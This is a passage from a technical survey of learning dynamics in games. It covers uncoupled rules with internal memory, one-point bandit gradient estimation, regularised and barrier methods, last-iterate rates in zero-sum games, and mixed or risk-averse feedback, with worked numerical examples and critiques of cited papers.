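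Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any convergent rule whose steps are easy to compute would imply P = PPAD. Easy steps do not by themselves make an equilibrium easy to compute, because the rule might need exponentially many of them. The paper also shows that a common type of proof, which treats the rule as a black box, is unlikely to settle the question.

### Rules with internal memory

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem assumes that a player's rule tracks only the player's strategy. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, study rules that also keep internal variables, such as a forecast or a smoothed history of payoffs. They note that earlier researchers had used such a rule to learn the equilibrium of the three-player game.

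A small example shows how this is possible. In the original game, let p_i = 1 − 2x_{i+1} be the slope of player i's payoff, and let the player keep a smoothed copy z_i of this signal:

dz_i/dt = 10(p_i − z_i),
dx_i/dt = p_i + 5(p_i − z_i).

The difference p_i − z_i measures how fast the signal is changing, so the player acts on a forecast of its payoff slope half a unit of time ahead. The player still uses only its own payoffs. Near the equilibrium, all six eigenvalues of the combined motion now have negative real parts, and errors shrink at a rate of at least 0.95. The trace argument no longer applies, because each internal variable contributes −10 to the trace.

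Toonsi and Shamma prove that such rules exist for every finite game that has a fully mixed equilibrium meeting a regularity condition that makes it isolated. In a fully mixed equilibrium, every player gives every move positive probability. Almost all finite games meet the regularity condition. Convergence is guaranteed only if the players start close enough to the equilibrium.

The right rule also depends on the game. If the three players in the ring want to match their successors instead of mismatching them, the rule above drives them away from (½, ½, ½). Toonsi and Shamma construct pairs of games in which any rule of this type that is stable at one game's fully mixed equilibrium is unstable at the other's. So a player that does not know which of the two games it is in cannot choose such a rule and be sure it is stable.

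To reach some mixed equilibria, a player also needs unstable internal variables, which would grow without limit under a constant payoff signal. Toonsi and Shamma propose, as a test of natural behaviour, that a player facing fixed payoffs should eventually settle on a best reply. Gradient play and other standard rules pass this test, but a player with unstable internal variables may fail it, even though its best reply to fixed payoffs is easy to find.

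## Learning from one's own cost alone

A player that sees only its own cost, one number per round, must work out from those numbers which changes to its action would lower that cost. It can do so only by trying different actions, while the other players are doing the same.

### A gradient from one number

A learner that tries two actions and compares their costs can be misled if the other players change their actions too. Suppose the two firms are producing about (0.5, 1.5), where firm 1's gradient is −0.5. Firm 1 tries 0.6 in one round and 0.4 in the next, while its rival tries 1.6 and then 1.4. Firm 1's cost is −0.48 both times, so it would wrongly conclude that its output doesn't affect its cost.

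Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games*, avoid the comparison by using an estimate that needs only one cost. They adapt it from earlier work on a single decision-maker. In each round, player i does the following:

1. It starts from a pivot x_i, its current guess at a good action.
2. It draws a random direction z_i, a vector of length 1, and plays x_i + δz_i, where δ is a small radius.
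3. It sees its cost c_i.
4. It computes ĝ_i = (d_i/δ) c_i z_i, where d_i is the dimension of its action, and moves the pivot by a projected gradient step that uses ĝ_i in place of the gradient.

A firm's output is a single number, so d_i is 1 and z_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With pivots (0.5, 1.5) and δ = 0.1, there are four equally likely outcomes.

| z_1, z_2 | Outputs played | Firm 1's cost | Firm 1's estimate |
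| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1, +1 | (0.6, 1.6) | −0.48 | −4.8 |
| +1, −1 | (0.6, 1.4) | −0.60 | −6.0 |
| −1, +1 | (0.4, 1.6) | −0.40 | +4.0 |
| −1, −1 | (0.4, 1.4) | −0.48 | +4.8 |

None of the four estimates is anywhere near −0.5, and half of them have the wrong sign. Their average is exactly −0.5.

### Why the average is nearly right

Take a single-number action and write f for the player's cost as a function of its own action. Averaging the estimate over z = ±1 gives

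(f(x + δ) − f(x − δ)) / 2δ.

This is the slope of a smoothed cost, the mean of f over the interval from x − δ to x + δ. In higher dimensions the smoothed cost is the mean over a ball of radius δ, and the divergence theorem replaces the one-line calculation. The factor d/δ is the ratio of the ball's surface area to its volume. The other players' perturbations are independent of z_i, so their only effect on the estimate's expected value is to smooth the cost over those players' actions as well.

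So ĝ_i is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed cost, which can differ from the gradient of the true cost by an amount of order δ. For example, a cost that is 0 for x < 0 and x² for x ≥ 0 has slope 0 at x = 0, but the estimate there has mean δ/2. In the linear market the two gradients are equal, because the average of a linear gradient over a symmetric set of points is its value at the center.

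The noise, however, grows as δ shrinks, because the estimate is a cost of ordinary size divided by δ. Its variance is therefore of order 1/δ². In the example, its standard deviation is about 4.9, roughly ten times the gradient it estimates. A firm that stopped updating would have to average about 100 rounds of estimates before the error was as small as the gradient. With δ = 0.01, it would need about 10,000.

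The perturbed action must also stay within the player's action set. A firm with a capacity of 3, for example, cannot try 3.1. Bravo and colleagues therefore pull each pivot slightly towards an interior point before adding the perturbation, which confines the pivots to a shrunken copy of the action set. This shifts the point at which the player estimates its gradient and adds another bias of order δ.

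### Balancing the two errors

Bravo and colleagues prove that in games satisfying Rosen's condition, the actions the players actually take converge to the Nash equilibrium with probability 1. The step size γ_t and the radius δ_t must both shrink to zero, with

Σ γ_t = ∞, Σ γ_t δ_t < ∞ and Σ γ_t²/δ_t² < ∞.

The first condition lets the players move as far as they need to. The other two keep the accumulated bias and noise finite. The choice γ_t = 1/t and δ_t = t^(−1/3) satisfies all three, and the terms of the last two sums are then both t^(−4/3).

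For strongly monotone games the same balance gives a rate. Let D_t be the expected squared distance from the pivots to equilibrium, W the diameter of the joint action set, Kδ a bound on the bias and V/δ² a bound on the mean squared size of the estimate. Expanding the square as for gradient play gives

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 2mγ) D_t + 2γKδW + γ²V/δ².

When the step size γ is proportional to 1/t, the squared distance to equilibrium has a bias term proportional to δ and a noise term proportional to 1/(tδ²). The two are of the same order when δ is of order t^(−1/3), so the squared distance after T rounds falls like T^(−1/3). If players observed noisy gradients instead of their costs, it would fall like 1/T.

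The middle term is where this argument gives away speed. It multiplies the bias by W, the largest distance there could be, although the players are much closer than that once they have learned something. Keeping the true distance, √D_t, allows the bound

2γKδ√D_t ≤ γmD_t + γK²δ²/m.

Half of the contraction offsets the first part, leaving an error of order δ² instead of δ. Balancing δ² against 1/(tδ²) gives δ = t^(−1/4) and a squared distance of order T^(−1/2).

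Bravo and colleagues had expected that closing the gap would require a more sophisticated estimate. Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff showed in *Improved Rates for Derivative Free Gradient Play in Strongly Monotone Games* (2021) that the original method already reaches the faster rate. They treated it as ordinary noisy gradient play on a slightly different game, with smoothed costs and smaller action sets. If the game Jacobian does not change too abruptly and δ is small, the altered game is still strongly monotone, and its equilibrium lies within a constant times δ of the original one. Making the squared error ten times smaller therefore takes about 100 times as many rounds, compared with 1,000 times as many under the 2018 bound.

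The constants are still large. For the two-firm market and a squared error of 0.01, the formula of Drusvyatskiy and colleagues guarantees success only after about 70 billion rounds, against 7,200 for the earlier bound with gradient feedback. The 70 billion figure is very pessimistic, since treating the noise as constant near (1, 1), with steps of 1/t and experiments of about 0.05, gives roughly 100,000 rounds.

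### Near the edge of the action set

A learner that explores with the same radius in every direction loses most when its best action is at an edge. Under the regulator's cap of 0.8 units, both firms would like to produce more. With δ = 0.1, a firm keeps its pivot at 0.7 or below so that its experiments stay legal. From a pivot of 0.7 it plays 0.6 or 0.8, and against a rival at 0.8 it gives up 0.08 per round on average. Without the cap, a firm that varies between 0.9 and 1.1 around its best output gives up only 0.01. The loss is of order δ² at an interior optimum, where the slope is zero, but of order δ at an edge, where the slope is not zero.

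When costs have curvature, the noise contributes regret of order (ln T)/δ². If each of the T rounds also adds a loss of δ, the best choice of δ gives total regret of about T^(2/3), while a loss of δ² per round would give about √T.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback*, remove the loss at the edge with a barrier, a function that grows without limit as an action nears the boundary. For a firm with a capacity of 3, they would use

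R(x) = −ln x − ln(3 − x).

The firm's radius is now A = (R″(x) + s_t)^(−1/2), where s_t grows like √t. The s_t term shrinks the experiments like t^(−1/4), as before, and the R″(x) term shrinks them further near an edge. At an output of 0.1, R″ is about 100, so the firm never varies its output by more than 0.1 and cannot leave the legal range. In higher dimensions the ball becomes an ellipsoid that is thin towards a nearby edge and wide along it, so the player keeps learning in the directions where it has room.

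Short experiments make the estimate noisier, since the player divides by A. But the barrier also shortens the step in the same directions, by a factor of about A². The pivot therefore moves by roughly

−η d c A z,

where c is the cost the player saw and η its step size. This is a small fraction of the experiment itself. A profitable experiment (c below zero) pulls the pivot towards the action tried, in proportion to the profit.

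On this scale, the noise in each round is at most a constant times η²d²L², where L bounds the costs. With η = 1/(2dL√t), the noise terms sum to order ln T over T rounds. In the analysis, the squared distance to equilibrium has a weight of order √T/(dL), so dividing the sum by this weight gives a squared distance of order d/√T, up to logarithms. A player using the rule also has regret of about d√T against any sequence of smooth, strongly convex costs. The players need to know L and the game-wide constant m.

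Neither rate can improve much in general. Lin and colleagues rely on a lower bound that Ohad Shamir proved in 2013 for a single player who sees its cost with random errors. The idea is easiest to see in one dimension, where two smooth, strongly convex costs can agree everywhere except near their minima, which are ε apart. Because the costs are smooth, they differ by at most order ε². A player with T noisy observations cannot detect a difference smaller than order T^(−1/2), so it cannot locate its minimum to a squared error below that order. The bound leaves open whether players who see exact costs could do better, since their only noise comes from their own experiments.

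Lin and colleagues simulated quantity competition among 10 to 100 firms, running the barrier rule and the simpler method for 1,000 rounds in each of 16 settings. The barrier rule ended closer to equilibrium in seven of the eight settings where the price at zero output was 10, but the simpler method ended closer in all eight where that price was 20. The barrier rule also takes more computing time per round, because each update requires solving a small optimisation problem, while the simpler method only cuts a number back to an interval.

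### Games that are only monotone

In these proofs, strong monotonicity pulls the players towards the equilibrium and offsets the errors in their gradient estimates. The circling game has no such pull, and its players drift away from the equilibrium even with exact gradients.

Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's remedy is to lend the game some curvature and slowly withdraw it. Suppose each player adds (ε/2)‖x_i‖² to its own cost. The joint gradient becomes F(x) + εx, which is strongly monotone with constant ε whenever the original game is monotone. This is Tikhonov regularisation, a standard tool for variational inequalities. In the standard version, the players would solve the altered game almost completely, reduce ε and solve again, but players who cannot communicate have no way to agree on when to move on. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour instead reduce ε a little in every round. In Tatarenko and Kamgarpour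 (2020), *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games*, the update is

μ_i(t + 1) = P(μ_i(t) − γ_t(ĝ_i(t) + ε_t μ_i(t))),

where μ_i is the pivot and P projects onto a slightly shrunken action set. The perturbations are normally distributed instead of having a fixed length, and a player whose draw falls outside its action set plays the nearest point inside. Their 2019 version did not keep the actions legal during learning.

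The step size γ, the spread of the perturbations, the margin at the edge and ε all shrink over time. The step size must shrink much faster than ε, because the pull towards equilibrium has strength γε while the noise has variance of order γ² over the squared spread. But the sum of γ_t ε_t must still be infinite, or the total pull could be too small to bring the players to equilibrium. One valid choice is γ_t = t^(−0.76), a spread of t^(−0.25), a margin of t^(−0.24) and ε_t = t^(−0.14).

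In matching pennies, each player chooses the probability of playing heads, and the only equilibrium is (0.5, 0.5). The added term moves the equilibrium to about (0.59, 0.35) when ε = 1 and to about (0.51, 0.49) when ε = 0.1. Under the schedule above, ε takes about 14 million rounds to fall to 0.1. When the equilibrium is in the interior, as it is here, the theory allows ε_t = t^(−0.23), which reaches 0.1 in about 22,000 rounds.

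If a game has many equilibria, the pull towards the origin leads the players to the one nearest to it. In the earlier example, where two players must together supply one unit, they end at (0.5, 0.5).

Tatarenko and Kamgarpour prove that the pivots converge with probability 1 and that the actions played converge in probability. They also bound the players' regret, though they say the bound may not be tight. They give no rate for the distance to equilibrium, and this method cannot give a uniform one. For a single player with cost (x − 1)⁴, the minimum of the altered cost is about 0.26 from the equilibrium at 1 when ε is 0.1, and higher powers can make convergence arbitrarily slow. Rates for merely monotone games therefore measure how much the players could still gain by changing their actions. *The Harder Path* credits Dong and colleagues (2024) with extending a rate of T^(−1/8) to smooth monotone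 games.

### Shared limits and a second observation

The same device works for players who share a constraint, such as the two firms that ship through a pipeline carrying 1.5 units. A fictitious player sets a price λ ≥ 0 for using the pipeline, and its cost is −λ(x_1 + x_2 − 1.5), so it raises the price when the firms ship more than 1.5 units in total and lowers it when they ship less. Each firm adds λ(x_1 + x_2 − 1.5) to its own cost. The equilibrium of this three-player game is the equal split from before, (0.75, 0.75), with a price of 0.75.

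The new game is monotone but never strongly monotone, because the price-setter's cost is linear in its own action. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games*, therefore add the vanishing term to the price but not to the firms' costs. With ε = 0.1 the price settles at about 0.65 and the firms ship about 1.57 units, slightly more than the pipeline holds, so the firms respect the limit only in the long run. No one has to play the price-setter, because every player sees how far the joint action is above or below the limit and can keep its own copy of the price. The copies agree if they start equal and follow the same schedule.

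When the original game is strongly monotone and the shared constraints are linear, the players' actions converge at a rate slightly slower than t^(−1/4) with one cost observation per round and slightly slower than t^(−1/2) with two. If the equilibrium is in the interior, the rates improve to nearly t^(−4/15) with one observation and to t^(−4/7) with two. These were the first rates for this problem with cost-only feedback.

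A second observation removes the 1/δ² from the variance. Suppose firm 1 also learns its cost of −0.5 at the unperturbed pivots (0.5, 1.5). It can subtract this from the cost of its experiment before multiplying by z_1/δ. The four estimates in the table become 0.2, −1.0, −1.0 and −0.2. Their average is still −0.5, but their spread is about a tenth of what it was and stays bounded however small δ becomes. This requires coordination, because the second observation gives the right cost to subtract only if the rival also plays its pivot.

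### Zero-sum games with sampled moves

In a finite game, a player who randomises usually sees only the cost of the move it draws, not its expected cost. Researchers now know the best possible convergence rates in this setting for two-player zero-sum games. They measure error by the exploitability gap, the total that the two players could gain by each switching to a best reply.

Standard no-regret rules bring the average strategies to equilibrium at rate T^(−1/2). *The Harder Path* proves that the latest strategies cannot keep up if neither player sees the other's moves. Its example is a game with two moves each, where the entries are the probabilities that the row player loses one unit to the column player:

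[2/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε; 1/3, 2/3].

In equilibrium, the column player plays each column half the time, whatever ε is. The row player should play the first row with probability 0.59 if ε is 0.05, and 0.43 if ε is −0.05. So it has to find out the sign of ε, which it can learn only from its losses.

If the column player is already at its equilibrium, both rows lose exactly half the time for every ε, so the row player learns nothing about which version of the game it is playing. If the column player instead plays the first column with probability ½ + a, the first row's chance of losing differs by 4aε between the two versions. For ε = 0.05 and a = 0.5, the difference is 0.1, which the row player can detect after a few dozen rounds. For a = 0.01, it is 0.002, and detecting it takes about 60,000 rounds.

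The row player's information depends on the column player's mistakes, and a guarantee about the latest strategies limits those mistakes. Ignoring constants, the row player can tell the two versions apart once the sum of a²ε² over the rounds reaches 1. If it cannot tell them apart, its error is of order ε.

| What has to be close to equilibrium | Mistakes the column player may make | Condition for learning | Best rate |
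| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average strategies | Large, in every round | Tε² ≥ 1 | T^(−1/2) |
| Latest strategies, in expectation | Large, in a share ε of rounds | Tε³ ≥ 1 | T^(−1/3) |
| Latest strategies, with high probability | Of size ε, in every round | Tε⁴ ≥ 1 | T^(−1/4) |

Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) give the general reason in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*. Low regret requires a good strategy in most rounds, while convergence of the latest strategy requires one in every round. Even for a single player facing uncertain options, some of the best rules fail the second requirement because they occasionally return to a bad option to check it. The conflict is sharper in a game, since a player may need its opponent to play badly too. If players do see each other's moves, the latest strategies also converge at the rate T^(−1/2), and *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence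 in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) attains this rate with the best dependence on the number of moves.

A simple scheme in *The Harder Path* achieves the best rate in expectation. In a share p of rounds, both players explore by running a standard no-regret rule. In all other rounds, they play the average that this rule has produced so far. After t rounds the average has an error of about (pt)^(−1/2), and exploring adds about p to the expected gap. The sum of these two terms is smallest at p = t^(−1/3), which gives the rate t^(−1/3). The players must explore in the same rounds, so they need a shared random number before they start. A second method in the same paper needs no shared randomness and reaches T^(−1/4) for the root-mean-square gap, but the players have to fix the number of rounds T in advance.

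Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, remove both requirements. Their players add a vanishing regularisation term, as Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's do, but use the barrier −Σ ln w_j, where the w_j are a player's probabilities. A player estimates the cost of the move it drew by dividing the observed cost by that move's probability, and sets the estimates for its other moves to zero. These estimates are correct on average but very noisy for rare moves. The barrier shortens the steps for those moves, much as it does near the edge in the rule of Lin and colleagues, and the noise stays bounded.

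Fiegel and colleagues' proof tracks the size of the regularised gradient instead of the distance to a moving target. With regularisation of order t^(−1/4) and steps of order t^(−3/4), each round multiplies the square of this size by about 1 − 2/t and adds noise of order t^(−3/2). The square is then of order t^(−1/2), and the gap is of order t^(−1/4) up to logarithms, with high probability in all rounds at once. They did not calculate the constants, but expect them to be large in theory and reasonable in practice.

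Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, reach the same rate when the two players choose points x and y from arbitrary convex sets and see the exact value x·Ay, where A is an unknown matrix. They build on the trick in which each player privately runs a learning rule but plays the average of its iterates so far. Phase n of play lasts about n³ rounds. In half of those rounds a player plays its average, and in the other half it mixes in a random action with weight n^(−2). The player then subtracts the outcomes in one half from those in the other and divides by the weight to find how good the random action was. Dividing by such a small weight does not make the noise large, because the opponent's experiments are equally small.

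After T rounds the players have completed about T^(1/4) phases. The average over n phases is within order 1/n of equilibrium, so after T rounds it is within order T^(−1/4). Both players must change phase at the same time, but neither needs to know the other's action set. A faster rule may exist, because the lower bounds in the table do not apply to this game, where players see an exact value, which gives more information than one random draw.

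## When some players see gradients and others only costs

The convergence results so far assume that every player has the same kind of feedback. In a real market, a dominant firm may watch its competitors' choices and work out its own gradient, while a smaller firm sees only its own profit. *Asymmetric Learning in Convex Games*, the 2025 revision of a 2023 paper by Wang, Yi and colleagues, studies games in which N_z of the N players see only their costs and the other N − N_z see their gradients.

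### Combining the two rules

Each player uses the best rule its feedback allows. A cost-only player perturbs its action around its pivot by a radius δ and updates with the one-point estimate. A gradient player plays its current action unperturbed and steps against the gradient it sees. That gradient is exact, but it is evaluated at the joint action actually played, which includes the cost-only players' perturbations.

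In the two-firm market at pivots (0.5, 1.5) with δ = 0.1, suppose firm 1 sees gradients while firm 2 sees only costs. Firm 2 produces 1.6 or 1.4, each half the time.

| Firm 2's output | Firm 1's gradient | Firm 2's cost | Firm 2's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | −0.4 | −1.44 | −14.4 |
| 1.4 | −0.6 | −1.54 | +15.4 |

Firm 1's gradient at the pivots is −0.5, so firm 2's experiments have caused an error of 0.1 in it. In general, this error is at most L_1δ√N_z, where L_1 bounds how fast a player's gradient changes with the joint action. The errors average out to zero when demand is linear, but a bias of order δ can remain when demand is curved.

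The proof for cost-only players also has to change. When everyone experiments, a player's gradient estimate equals, on average, the gradient of a smoothed cost, which averages the true cost over all players' experiments. Gradient players do not experiment, so the smoothed cost should no longer average over changes in their actions. Suppose player 1 has cost x_1x_2² and sees only costs, while player 2 sees gradients. Player 1's estimate has mean x_2², its true gradient. The old smoothed cost has gradient x_2² + δ², because it includes experiments that player 2 does not make.

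Wang and colleagues therefore smooth only over the cost-only players' experiments and hold the gradient players at whatever they play in that round. The smoothed cost then changes from round to round, but the estimate is still correct on average because the gradient players choose their actions before anyone draws that round's random directions. The smoothed cost is also convex in the player's own action and differs from the true cost by at most L_0δ√N_z, where L_0 limits how fast costs change.

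### Regret

The first theorem covers all convex games with bounded costs that do not change too abruptly. Gradient players use the step t^(−1/2). Cost-only players use the step N_z^(−1/4) t^(−3/4) and experiments of size N_z^(−1/4) t^(−1/4). After T rounds, the expected regret is of order

- N_z^(1/4) T^(3/4) for each cost-only player,
- T^(1/2) for each gradient player.

The gradient players' half is Zinkevich's bound, which holds whatever the others do.

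The bound for cost-only players depends on N_z because the gap between the smoothed and true costs is L_0δ√N_z. Wang and colleagues conclude that a cost-only player's bound improves when some of its rivals see gradients, but this improvement comes from their method of proof. A player can treat the other players' experiments as part of that round's cost function and smooth over only its own experiment. The gap is then at most L_0δ, and the regret is of order T^(3/4) however many players lack gradients. So the theorem is not evidence that a poorly informed player does better among well-informed rivals.

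### One uninformed player slows the whole group

The second theorem is about convergence in strongly monotone games. All players use the step 1/(mt), and the cost-only players experiment with radius δ_t = N_z^(1/6) / (N^(1/3) t^(1/3)). The expected squared distance to equilibrium after T rounds is then of order

N_z^(2/3) N^(2/3) T^(−1/3) + (N − N_z)/T.

To see where this comes from, let D_t be the expected squared distance in round t, η the step and m the strong monotonicity constant. Leaving out constants, one round of play gives

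D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 2mη)D_t + N_z η²/δ² + (N − N_z)η² + N√N_z ηδ.

The second term is the noise in the cost-only players' estimates, the third is the overshoot of the gradient players, and the last is the bias that the experiments cause for all players. With η proportional to 1/t, the noise adds an error of order N_z/(tδ²) and the bias adds an error of order N√N_z δ. Setting these equal gives δ³ = √N_z/(Nt), which is the theorem's choice of radius, and substituting it back gives the first term of the rate. With N_z = 0 the rate is N/T, and with N_z = N it is N^(4/3) T^(−1/3).

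The table below shows what the two theorems give for ten players and a million rounds, again without constants. The regret column is the sum of all ten players' bounds.

| Cost-only players | Squared distance to equilibrium | Total regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00001 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 41,000 |
| 5 | 0.136 | 241,000 |
| 10 | 0.215 | 562,000 |

When one of ten players sees only costs instead of gradients, the bound on the distance to equilibrium rises about 4,600-fold. If the other nine lose their gradients too, the bound rises by a further factor of less than five. With one cost-only player, the group would need about 10^17 rounds to bring the bound back down to 0.00001.

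(The regret column also corrects a slip in both versions of the paper, which put the mixed group's total regret above that of a pure cost-only group and below that of a pure gradient group. It is the other way round.)

The proof has to add the players' errors together because strong monotonicity guarantees progress only for the group as a whole. The slowdown also comes from the game itself, because firm 1's gradient depends on what firm 2 is producing now. If firm 2 is still 0.2 above its equilibrium output, firm 1's best reply is 0.1 below its own equilibrium output, even if firm 1 has perfect information about its own cost.

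### How much of the slowdown is real

Both theorems give upper bounds, so the table shows guarantees, not what players would experience. Wang and colleagues say that T^(−1/3) is not the best possible rate and leave improving it to future work. The sharper calculation for groups where every player sees only costs multiplies the bias by the players' current distance instead of the largest possible distance. It seems to carry over directly when the equilibrium is in the interior of the action sets, and it gives T^(−1/2), which after a million rounds is still a thousand times larger than 1/T.

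Something like this is unavoidable if costs come with random errors. If the players do not affect one another, the game can still be strongly monotone, and the group's squared distance from equilibrium is at least that of its one cost-only player. By Shamir's lower bound, that player cannot in general do better than order T^(−1/2).

If costs are exact, I would expect much less of the slowdown to be inherent.

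A cost-only player can subtract the previous round's cost before dividing by δ. *Risk-Averse No-Regret Learning in Online Convex Games* (Wang, Shen and Zavlanos, 2022) uses this technique, called residual feedback. The subtraction leaves the average of the estimate unchanged because last round's cost does not depend on this round's random direction. In the example above, if the pivots barely move between rounds, firm 2's estimates become 0 when it repeats its last experiment and 1 when it switches. They still average 0.5, but the swings of about 15 are gone, and the estimate stays bounded however small δ becomes. Random errors in the costs would bring back large swings, since the player would divide those errors by δ too.

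The second theorem also requires players to have information that is not local. Every player's step depends on m, and a cost-only player's radius depends on how many players lack gradients. The adaptive rule AdaOGD from *Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games* does not require m, but it applies only to players who see gradients.

The two theorems use different steps and radii, so they don't describe the same play. Wang and colleagues note that convergence implies low regret. For a cost-only player, though, a squared distance to equilibrium of order t^(−1/3) means a distance of order t^(−1/6) in each round. Summed over T rounds, this gives a regret bound of order T^(5/6), which is worse than the T^(3/4) of the first theorem.

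### Ten firms

The main experiment is a market of ten firms. Firm i has cost

C_i = x_i(a_i x_i/2 + b_i Σ_{j≠i} x_j − e_i) + 1,

with a_i between 1.4 and 2, b_i equal to 0.2 or 0.3, and output between 0 and 3. The equilibrium outputs range from 0.026 to 0.61. Wang and colleagues ran the mixed algorithm for 3,000 rounds with one, four and nine cost-only firms, and compared it with the two pure methods, averaging over 50 runs. The mixed groups always did worse than the pure gradient group and better than the pure cost-only group, and they did worse the more firms lacked gradients. With nine cost-only firms, convergence was about as slow as with ten.

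In a run with five firms of each kind, the gradient firms got closer to their equilibrium outputs than the cost-only firms and had much lower regret. The parameters make this likely, because one rival's error has little effect on a gradient firm. If a rival's output is off by 1 unit, a firm's best reply moves by b_i/a_i, which is between 0.1 and 0.2 here, compared with 0.5 in the two-firm market. A market with stronger cross-effects would be a harder test.

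Two of the published numbers are inconsistent. The paper gives m = 1.284, but m can be at most 1.2. If firm 3 raises its output by 1 and firm 8 cuts its output by 1, their gradients change by 1.2 and −1.2, so the inner product in the definition of m is 2.4 for a squared distance of 2. The discrepancy hardly matters, since the experiment used the step 0.6/t anyway.

The second, more serious problem is that the paper gives the radius in the experiments as 0.5/t, where the theorem has t^(−1/3). A cost-only firm moves its pivot by its step times its cost divided by the radius, which with these settings is 1.2 times its cost in every round. Near equilibrium the costs lie between about 0.7 and 1, so the pivots would keep jumping by 0.8 units or more unless they hit a limit. The curves show convergence, so they must come from other settings.

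The constant 1 in the cost function also adds noise, although it does not affect the game. The one-point estimate multiplies the whole cost, including fixed costs, by the random direction. For firm 1, whose cost at equilibrium is 0.675 with the constant and −0.325 without it, the constant roughly doubles the noise. For firm 7, which produces almost nothing, the constant causes nearly all the noise. Some of the gap between the gradient firms and the cost-only firms therefore comes from the choice to include the constant, and residual feedback would remove that part.

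### Why a risk-averse player loses its gradient

Players can also differ in feedback because they differ in what they want. When costs are random, a player may care more about its bad outcomes than its average. A common way to model this is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and with α = 0.05 it is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. The cost at which that worst fraction begins is the value at risk. If each random cost is convex in the player's own action, so is its CVaR, and the game remains convex.

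A risk-neutral player can learn from single draws. The gradient of one random cost is a noisy but unbiased observation of the gradient of the average cost. For a risk-averse player, the relevant gradient is the average over the worst outcomes only:

∇_i C_i(x) = E[∇_i J_i(x, ξ_i) given that J_i(x, ξ_i) is at or above the value at risk],

where J_i is the random cost and ξ_i is the source of randomness. To use this formula, the player must know whether the outcome it has just seen belongs to the worst share. That depends on the whole distribution of its cost at the current joint action, and so on what the other players are doing. Wang and colleagues therefore treat risk-averse players as having cost-only feedback.

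Even the cost is hard for a risk-averse player to observe. With a single draw, the average of the worst half is just that draw, so a player that used single draws in the one-point estimate would learn to minimise its average cost, as if it were risk-neutral. Small samples underestimate the risk on average. If ξ is uniform between 0 and 0.4, its worst half averages 0.3, but the larger of two draws averages 0.267 and the worst four of eight draws average 0.289.

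In Wang, Shen and Zavlanos (2022), all players hold their actions fixed for n_t plays in each round t, so that each can estimate its CVaR from the costs it observes. The number n_t is proportional to (T − t + 1)^a, with a between 0 and 1, so it falls over time. With high probability, regret over T rounds is then of order T^(1 − a/4), up to logarithms. As a approaches 1, this approaches T^(3/4), the same as for risk-neutral cost-only players, but the T rounds then take on the order of T² plays. Average regret therefore falls with the number of plays P like P^(−1/8), instead of P^(−1/4) for the risk-neutral players. The players must also agree on the schedule in advance, because a player's cost distribution changes when a rival changes its action.

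The error in the estimated CVaR is at most of order U/(α√n), where U bounds the costs and n is the number of draws. The bound is ten times larger for a player who considers the worst 5% of outcomes (α = 0.05) than for one who considers the worst half (α = 0.5). The player then divides the estimated CVaR by δ to get its gradient estimate, so the error is divided by δ too.

Reusing old observations reduces the number of plays needed. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Zeroth-Order Momentum Method for Risk-Averse Online Convex Games*, keep a running estimate of the cost distribution, which in each round is β times the old estimate plus 1 − β times the new observations. With β = 0.9 and the same number of draws each round, the estimate is about as precise as one from 19 rounds of data. But the old data come from earlier joint actions, so the estimate lags when the players change their actions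 quickly. The method also uses residual feedback. Its regret bound only matches the best earlier one, but it did better than the existing methods in a simulated market.

### How risk aversion moves the equilibrium

In the second experiment of *Asymmetric Learning in Convex Games*, two firms each sell at a price of 2 minus total output. Each pays a fixed cost of 1 plus 0.2 + ξ_i per unit, where ξ_i is uniform between 0 and 0.4. Firm 1 minimises its CVaR at level 0.5 and sees only costs, while Firm 2 is risk-neutral and sees its gradient.

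Firm 1 acts as if ξ_1 were 0.3, and firm 2 uses the true average, 0.2. Setting their gradients to zero gives 2x_1 + x_2 = 1.5 and x_1 + 2x_2 = 1.6, so the equilibrium is (0.4667, 0.5667). The same calculation gives the equilibrium when neither firm or both firms are risk-averse.

| Risk-averse firms | Equilibrium | Firm 1's average cost | Firm 2's average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | (0.533, 0.533) | 0.716 | 0.716 |
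| Firm 1 | (0.467, 0.567) | 0.736 | 0.679 |
| Both | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Firm 1's caution helps its rival, which produces more because firm 1 produces less. Firm 1 is worse off even by its own measure, since its CVaR is 0.782 at this equilibrium and would be 0.769 if both firms produced 0.533. If both firms are cautious, both do better on average than two risk-neutral firms, because they produce less and the price is higher.

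Wang and colleagues report that over 10,000 rounds the mixed algorithm approached (0.4667, 0.5667) faster than the method in which both firms use only costs. The theorems do not cover this case, because they assume that a cost-only player sees its exact cost, whereas firm 1 sees a few draws. The number of draws also falls from eight to one, so by the end firm 1 observes what a risk-neutral firm would. As with the ten firms, the published settings cannot have produced the published curves, because the stated step size, 0.005/t, is too small. The steps add up to about 0.05 over 10,000 rounds, so even a firm that saw exact gradients against a fixed rival would close only about a tenth of the distance to its best reply.

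In this market, risk aversion shifts the equilibrium but leaves the game strongly monotone with the same constant. This is not always so. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning of Nash Equilibria in Risk-Averse Games*, give an example in which the randomness affects how strongly the players influence each other. With simple constants, player i's cost is

x_i² + x_1x_2 − x_i + (4/3)x_1x_2ξ_i,

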